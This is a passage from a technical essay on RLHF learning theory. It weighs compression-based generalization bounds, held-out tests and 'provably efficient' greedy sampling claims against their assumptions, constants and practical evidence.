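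The bound may still be useful for design, since it suggests clipping a larger share of log-ratios when data are scarce, about 4% with the numbers above. But it can't certify a policy as Zhu, Alur and Kang's bound can.

Developers could instead certify how often a reward model agrees with raters, because they can check each prediction against a rater's label. With 60,000 comparisons and a 4,000-bit update, the compression penalty is about 15 percentage points. A reward model that matches 75% of its training labels would be guaranteed to match at least about 60% of new ones. This guarantee covers only new comparisons from the same source, so it may not hold for the responses that a policy produces after training against the reward model.

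The closest published results concern safety judges, models that classify responses as safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certified five judges with up to 8 billion parameters on four labelled datasets. Its most compact adapter is a version of TinyLoRA that uses one scaling factor for the whole network. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the smallest version of this adapter takes 80 bits, 64 for its weights and 16 for the scaling factor.

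On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 examples, the compact adapters have guaranteed error rates of 17% to 23%, depending on the judge. Ordinary LoRA adapters need between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and their bounds are vacuous on every dataset. Yet their error rates on BeaverTails test data are 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than those of the compact adapters, so choosing the adapter with the best guarantee would produce a less accurate judge.

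### A held-out test is usually tighter

Developers can also set some prompts aside, train on the rest and measure the finished model's accuracy on the prompts they kept back. Training didn't use those prompts, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, without any allowance for the number of possible models. With 10,000 fresh prompts and 95% confidence, the true accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2\times 10{,}000}}\approx 0.012$$

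below the measured accuracy. This requires no theory of the model. It holds for a table, a transformer or an adapter of any size, and for the teacher as well as the student. To get the same margin from the compression bound with a 4,000-bit update, developers would need about 9.3 million prompts.

Zhu, Alur and Kang left most of their prompts unused in the final training runs. Each of the two training stages used 200 steps of 64 prompts, so the final runs used at most 25,600 prompts in each domain, less than 6% of even the smallest dataset. If all 4,096 evaluation prompts had come from the unused part, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of 1.9 points instead of 6 to 11. Their own theorem for data from a new domain drops the compression term because that data is also not used in training.

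Foong and colleagues tested PAC-Bayes bounds on simple artificial classification tasks with only 30 to 60 examples. Compression bounds might be more attractive when data are this scarce, because holding examples back for a test set weakens the model. They optimized both the learning method and the PAC-Bayes bound to make the guarantees as tight as possible. The results were competitive with a common test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of errors, gave better guarantees.

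The smallest dataset that Lamb and colleagues used has 792 examples. Suppose a judge trained on all of them with an 80-bit update gets 5% wrong. Their compression bound then guarantees an error rate below about 19%. If developers instead train on half the examples and the judge gets 5% of the other half wrong, the binomial bound guarantees an error rate below about 7%. The compression bound would give the better guarantee only if losing half the training data raised the judge's error rate to at least about 16%. This seems unlikely for a judge that was already capable before fine-tuning.

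### What learning theory adds to a test

The guarantee from a held-out test comes from learning theory, which also shows how quickly that guarantee weakens when developers reuse the test set. If they evaluate 100 checkpoints on the same 10,000 prompts and keep the best, the margin rises from 0.012 to only 0.020, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of checkpoints. If they keep changing the training method in response to test results, there is no longer a simple count of the models to account for. A compression bound still holds, because it covers every model with a short enough description, however developers found the model.

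Theory can also help explain why a model generalizes. A test result depends only on the numbers of errors and examples, so it can't show which property of the update matters. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the tightness of the certificates was much more closely related to the length of the update than to the size of the model.

Morris and colleagues suggest why reinforcement learning may need only short updates. A correct-or-incorrect reward carries at most one bit of information per response. A written demonstration contains much more, and a model that imitates it also has to learn details that don't matter for the task. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 school mathematics problems while changing only 13 parameters, or 208 bits. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitating written solutions raised it to 83%.

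Zhu, Alur and Kang's formula gives a penalty of about 10 points for 208 bits and 7,500 problems. If training accuracy was also about 91%, the guaranteed accuracy would be about 81%, which is above the starting point. But the same paper lists a score of 88% for the untrained model under a different evaluation set-up, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. The bound would still be valid, because it applies to the score regardless of what caused the improvement.

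A short update is enough for good generalization, but it isn't necessary. The ordinary LoRA judges do better on new data than the compact ones, even though their compression bounds are vacuous. Their updates may have a shorter description that current compression methods don't find, or the judges may generalize for a reason unrelated to length.

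## How should a practitioner weigh a claim of provable efficiency?

A held-out test can only judge a model that already exists. Developers choosing a method need advice earlier, and theory papers often offer it as a claim that some method is provably efficient. Six questions help in judging such a claim:

1. What families of models and preferences does the theorem assume?
2. Which quantities does the bound depend on, and how large are they in practice?
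3. Did the researchers run the algorithm they analyzed?
4. Can a developer measure whether the assumptions hold?
5. Does a simpler method have the same guarantee?
6. Do the experiments vary the quantity that the theorem says matters?

The first two come first because they need only the paper and a calculator. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim worth checking against all six. It proves that a very simple method has logarithmic regret when it gathers comparisons during training. On a fixed dataset, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, whereas XPO's guarantee is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

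### Where the fast rates come from

The KL penalty makes these rates possible. A policy's shortfall is $\beta$ times its divergence from the best policy. If the learner's reward estimates are off by small errors $\Delta(y)$, the two policies are close, and

$$\text{shortfall}\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}{2\beta},$$

where the variance is over the policy's own responses. Suppose the best policy gives two responses equally often, $\beta=0.1$, and the estimated reward gap is off by 0.02. The shortfall is then 0.0005, and halving the error cuts it to a quarter of that. Estimation errors shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so the shortfall shrinks as $1/n$. Over $T$ rounds, shortfalls of this kind add up to about $\log T$. Without the penalty, the learner would always give the response it thinks best, and a wrong choice would cost the whole gap between the two rewards. The loss would then shrink only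 as fast as the error itself.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for base models with good coverage, along with a lower bound of the same order. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the coverage condition for a learner that gathers its own data. The method adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose rewards are uncertain. Its regret is of order $d\log(NT/\delta)/\beta$, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward models and $d$ is the eluder dimension. The proof keeps the KL terms that earlier proofs discarded, and adds up squared errors instead of the errors themselves. The learner receives numerical rewards rather than comparisons.

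For fixed datasets, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts a similar term, so that the policy avoids responses about which the data provide little information. The data then need to cover only the best policy, and a lower bound shows that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* extends fast rates to other strongly convex penalties, but its logarithmic bound grows with the fourth power of the number of features. For 4,096 features, that factor is about $2.8\times10^{14}$.

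Wu and colleagues drop both the bonus and the subtraction. In each round, their method fits a model to all the comparisons so far and adopts the optimal policy for that model. It then compares one response from this policy with one from the base model. "Greedy" means that the learner acts on its current estimate, but the policy is still random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate for the optimal policy gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the base model's. The policy can therefore still produce any response the base model can, so the learner keeps exploring without a bonus.

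### Which models and preferences does it cover?

The theorem allows any finite family of reward models that contains the true one, and standard arguments extend it to infinite families, so the reward model need not be tabular. The policy, however, is still unrestricted, as in the tabular setting. After each fit, the learner switches to the exact optimal policy for the estimated reward, which a language model with shared parameters may be unable to represent. A developer could instead sample from that policy by drawing responses from the base model and rejecting most of them, but at $\beta=0.1$ this could take up to 22,000 draws per response on average.

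The paper covers Bradley-Terry and also a *general preference model*, which allows any win probabilities, including cycles. There may then be no reward to maximize, so the goal becomes finding a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent, with a KL penalty on both. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, and the base model gives all three equally often, the solution is to keep giving them equally often. The general model removes the error from assuming Bradley-Terry, but the family of preference models must still contain the true win probabilities.

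### What do the constants come to?

The main theorems give the online regret as order $e^{1/\beta}\,d\log(NT/\delta)$, but the proofs in the appendix give much larger factors. At $\beta=0.1$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000, while the factor is $4e^{1+2/\beta}/\beta$, or about $5\times10^{10}$, in the Bradley-Terry proof and about $2\times10^{43}$ in the proof for general preferences. Even with Bradley-Terry preferences, a million candidate reward models, a failure probability of 1% and an eluder dimension of 1, the guarantee does not improve on the worst case for an untrained base model until there are about 4 trillion comparisons.

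For a fixed dataset and Bradley-Terry preferences, the theorem requires

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6\,e^{1+2/\beta}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $C$ measures how well the data cover the base model's responses, and equals 1 if the base model wrote both responses in every pair. The table uses $C=1$, a million reward models, a failure probability of 1% and a permitted shortfall of 0.1.

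| $\beta$ | Largest possible shortfall of the base model | Comparisons required, as stated | Comparisons required with $e^{1/\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 22,000 | 8,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 330,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 15 trillion | 660 million |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | $1.4\times10^{22}$ | 29 trillion |

The last column corrects a loose step in the proof, which uses a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ for replacing one policy's response with the base model's, although the paper's own lemma gives $e^{1/\beta}$. Another step makes the bound too small. It multiplies a squared error by $2e$, about 5, but the argument gives $(2e)^2$, about 30, so all the figures in the last two columns should be several times larger. Neither correction changes the rate in $\varepsilon$.

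At $\beta=1$, developers could easily collect the required 22,000 comparisons, but the theorem would guarantee only that the trained model falls short by at most 0.1, and the untrained base model already falls short by at most 0.12. At $\beta=0.1$, training could achieve much more, but the guarantee requires more comparisons than developers could feasibly collect. These figures also assume a family of only a million reward models. Covering all settings of an 8-billion-parameter network would multiply every requirement by about 5 billion.

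A policy can also have low regret and still earn little reward. Suppose a good response has a reward of 1, a bad one has a reward of 0, and the base model gives the good one 10% of the time. At $\beta=1$, a policy with zero regret gives the good response only 23% of the time. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point, that logarithmic regret on the penalized objective need not mean good performance on reward alone.

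They also show that, in a table with one prompt and $K$ responses, regret over $T$ rounds is logarithmic only while $\beta$ is above about $\sqrt{K/T}$. Below that, it grows as $\sqrt{KT}$, as it would without a penalty, and nearly matching lower bounds show that no method can do much better. With 60,000 rounds and $\beta=0.1$, regret is logarithmic only for tables of at most about 600 responses.

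Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even the fast rates can seem pessimistic next to practice, because they measure the wrong thing for the many applications that need only the best response, not the exact probabilities of the others. If one of two responses has a reward higher by 1, a majority vote over 100 comparisons picks the wrong one less than once in 40,000 times, and about seven more comparisons halve the bound on that risk. Kang proves a general version of this result for greedy methods, in which the number of comparisons grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

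The result assumes that the best response beats every alternative by a fixed margin under every reward model in the family. That is plausible for a short list of distinct answers, but much less so for free text, where changing one word of the best response often gives another that is almost as good. The proof also shows that a suitable constant exists without giving its value, so a practitioner can't use it to calculate how much data to collect.

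### The algorithm and its assumptions

In their Bradley-Terry experiments, Wu and colleagues used a problem small enough that they could run the algorithm they had analyzed. Prompts and responses were lists of five numbers, there were six possible responses, and the reward was linear in the products of those numbers. Developers of a language model can't refit a reward model exactly after every comparison or compute the exact optimal policy. They would use large batches and gradient steps instead, which the proof doesn't cover.

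For general preferences, the optimistic method intended as a baseline was too hard to implement, so the experiments used a tournament instead, in which the best of several sampled responses becomes the second response in the pair. The results therefore compare greedy sampling with a substitute for the method in the earlier theory.

Some of the conditions are easier to check than others. The limit on probability ratios follows from $\beta$ and the range of the reward, so it is not an extra assumption. Developers can check the range of their reward model's scores on samples, though not the range of the true reward. If rewards have a range of 5 instead of 1, the exponent $2/\beta$ becomes $10/\beta$. As with XPO, nobody can confirm that the family contains the truth.

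The paper defines its coverage term $C$ using the responses that appear in the dataset. Taken literally, this makes $C$ infinite for a language model, since no dataset contains every response that the base model could give. The proof works if $C$ is defined using the distribution that produced the data instead. That distribution is known when the base model wrote the responses, but usually not for a public dataset that mixes other models' answers. Zhao, Ji and colleagues use a coverage measure that also accounts for how reward models generalize between responses. A developer can estimate it from counts in the tabular case and from feature covariances in a linear model. For neural networks, Zhao, Ji and colleagues point to heuristic approximations, which may help in choosing data but don't preserve the guarantee.

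### Does a simpler method have the same guarantee?

Wu and colleagues' theorem for fixed datasets covers a simpler method than their online one. Developers could collect every comparison from the base model, fit the reward once and adopt the resulting policy. With $C=1$, this method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, as the online method does, and its bound does not depend on the eluder dimension. The theorems therefore give no reason to gather comparisons online if only the final policy matters.

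The online method has an advantage if performance during data collection matters. A learner that samples only from the base model loses the same amount in every round, while one that samples greedily loses less as it learns. The earlier analysis of how new rounds improve coverage gives a better theoretical reason for on-policy data, because its bound separates the effect of poor initial coverage from the effect of the required precision.

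The comparison between greedy sampling and exploration bonuses also depends on $\beta$. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* proves a regret bound for greedy sampling of order $e^{2/\beta}\log T\log(NT/\delta)/\beta$. The bound for a method with bonuses has the eluder dimension $d$ in place of $e^{2/\beta}\log T$. With $\beta=0.1$ and 60,000 rounds, greedy sampling has the smaller bound only if $d$ is above about 5 billion. A large network might exceed that, but then both bounds are useless. Greedy sampling's practical advantage is that it doesn't have to compute a bonus, which requires finding how much any two plausible reward models could disagree about a response.

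### Do the experiments vary the right quantity?

The theorem's regret bound depends heavily on $\beta$ through the factor $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$. Wu and colleagues tested $\beta$ at 1, 0.5 and about 0.33, a range over which this factor grows 164-fold. They conclude that greedy sampling converges at all three values, but they don't compare the growth in regret with the growth in the bound. In their main experiments, at $\beta=1$, greedy sampling and the optimistic methods had similar regret, with greedy sampling slightly worse in the long run. This supports the claim that bonuses are unnecessary on small problems with a strong penalty, but it doesn't show what happens at $\beta=0.1$ or with a neural network.

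*When Greedy Sampling Explores* contains a more informative test, with values of $\beta$ from 2 down to 0.0005. The problem is even smaller, with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the method with bonuses when the penalty was strong or moderate. When the penalty was very weak, greedy sampling sometimes stayed on poor responses, and the method with bonuses did better. The experiment supports the predicted reversal but not the exponential factor, because at the weakest penalty $e^{2/\beta}$ is $e^{4000}$, while regret over 5,000 rounds can't exceed 10,000.

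### Have bounds ever predicted real training?

Zhao, Ye and colleagues suggest that fast rates help explain why language models improve so much from tens of thousands of samples, whereas older deep reinforcement learning needed far more. The theory is consistent with that, but a simpler explanation is that language models start from pretraining. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the penalty while keeping the base model fixed.

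Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, ran a much more direct test on games. They listed every state in 155 deterministic environments from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid, some of which had more than 100 million states. This let them calculate several theoretical bounds exactly for each environment. They then trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, and recorded how many steps each needed to find an optimal policy.

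They also proposed a new measure, the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many moves ahead an agent must search exhaustively if it judges each resulting position by playing randomly from there. With $A$ actions and games of $T$ steps, the worst-case bound grows as $A^T$, while the new bound is $T^2A^H$ for an effective horizon of $H$. The table compares the bounds with PPO's results on the environments PPO solved.

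| Bound based on | Rank correlation with steps needed | Median factor between bound and result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | $7.2\times10^{10}$ |
| Exploration bonuses | 0.26 | 20 |
| Time to visit everything at random | 0.35 | $6.3\times10^{6}$ |
| Planning window | 0.69 | $1.1\times10^{5}$ |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 |

The bound in the second row was usually within a factor of about 20 of the right number, but it was almost useless for telling easy environments from hard ones. The planning-window bound was off by a factor of about 100,000, yet it ranked environments by difficulty fairly well. A bound can therefore help in choosing between tasks even when it is far too inaccurate for budgeting data, and the reverse is also possible.

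The effective horizon predicted the benefit of *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, less well. Across 77 modified environments, its correlation with the change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound did better for DQN, at 0.70. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their measure requires a full table of the environment and ignores generalization between similar states. Both limits are serious for language models. Text generation is deterministic, as their theory requires, but it has too many states to list.

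Some of the language-model studies described earlier similarly test a single theoretical quantity rather than a complete bound, such as reward variance, the CHES score or the coverage profile. To match the games study more fully, researchers could train many policies with different base models, reward models and values of $\beta$, then check whether each bound ranks the runs correctly. They could use a fixed reward model in place of human raters so that they know the true reward.

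### Does adoption in training recipes count as evidence?

DPO is a clear case of theory reaching practice. Its loss comes from a closed-form solution that assumes a tabular setting, and Zhao, Ye and colleagues cite its use in Meta's Llama models. Its popularity is evidence that the loss takes little compute and works well enough, but not that DPO and RLHF give the same policy in a large network, since a team can adopt a useful loss without testing that.

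On-policy data has fairly good experimental support. In the experiments discussed earlier, training on fresh responses usually worked better than training on a fixed set, although some of those experiments also gave the on-policy method more labels. Wu and colleagues also say that iterative training, which collects new comparisons from the updated model, is popular in practice. The case for exploration bonuses is weaker, because XPO's gains over iterative DPO on chat benchmarks were within the variation between training runs.

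When a published recipe includes a choice that theory recommends, the most useful evidence is a second run that omits that choice but uses the same labels and amount of compute. If the developers also changed the data or the base model, a better final score doesn't show which change helped.

### What each kind of result can support

| Kind of result | Reasonable use | What a developer still has to do |
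|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | Designing a loss or checking code on a small problem | Test whether the network can get close to the target |
| Counterexample | Diagnosing a failure | Check that its conditions hold in the actual data |
| Rate or trade-off | Choosing an experiment | Vary the quantity in the theorem |
| Worst-case bound on data | Seeing which factors could make a problem hard | Run pilots to set the budget |
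| Bound computed for a finished model | Supporting a narrow safety claim | Use prompts like those in deployment and measure the relevant harm |

Given the greedy-sampling results, developers could first try iterative training without an exploration bonus, then lower $\beta$ in steps and watch for when progress stalls. If the policy settles on one kind of answer while better ones exist, the KL penalty may be too weak to preserve the randomness that greedy sampling relies on. A stronger penalty or the bonus would then be worth testing.

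The rate in a bound can help a practitioner budget for data, even if the constant is no help. Doubling the data halves an error that falls as $1/n$, but reduces one that falls as $1/\sqrt n$ by only 29%. A few pilot runs with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons could show which rate fits better. The faster rate may appear only late in training, since it requires reward errors that are small compared with $\beta$.

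The theorem is of little use in a safety claim. It bounds an average of reward minus a penalty, the narrow sense of "aligned" discussed at the start, and the bound is vacuous for realistic networks. To claim that a model rarely gives dangerous medical advice, a developer needs to measure how often it does, for example on held-out prompts.

### The theorists' reply

Many theorists would agree with much of this. Ji and colleagues call their analysis a "first step" and describe the one-prompt table as a minimalist model of online learning. Wu and colleagues list the exponential factors, the restriction to single-turn conversations and the lack of large-scale experiments as matters for future work. On this view, simplified models are useful for finding out which ideas work, but their theorems should not be read as guarantees about deployed systems.

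The fast-rate papers support that reply. For general preferences, Wu and colleagues' regret bound contains the factor $e^{9/\beta}/\beta^3$, which is about $10^{42}$ at $\beta=0.1$. Less than a year later, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* reduced it to $e^{1/\beta}/\beta$, or about 220,000, for the same algorithm. Almost all of the original constant came from the proof, not the method, so a practitioner would have been wrong to reject greedy sampling because of the first bound.

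The reply is less convincing as a defense of how papers advertise their results. Some readers will see a title that calls a method provably efficient for RLHF but never read the appendix, and many of them will think the claim applies to training language models. Stating the dependence on $\beta$ in the abstract, with its value at a common setting such as 0.1, would prevent most of this misunderstanding.
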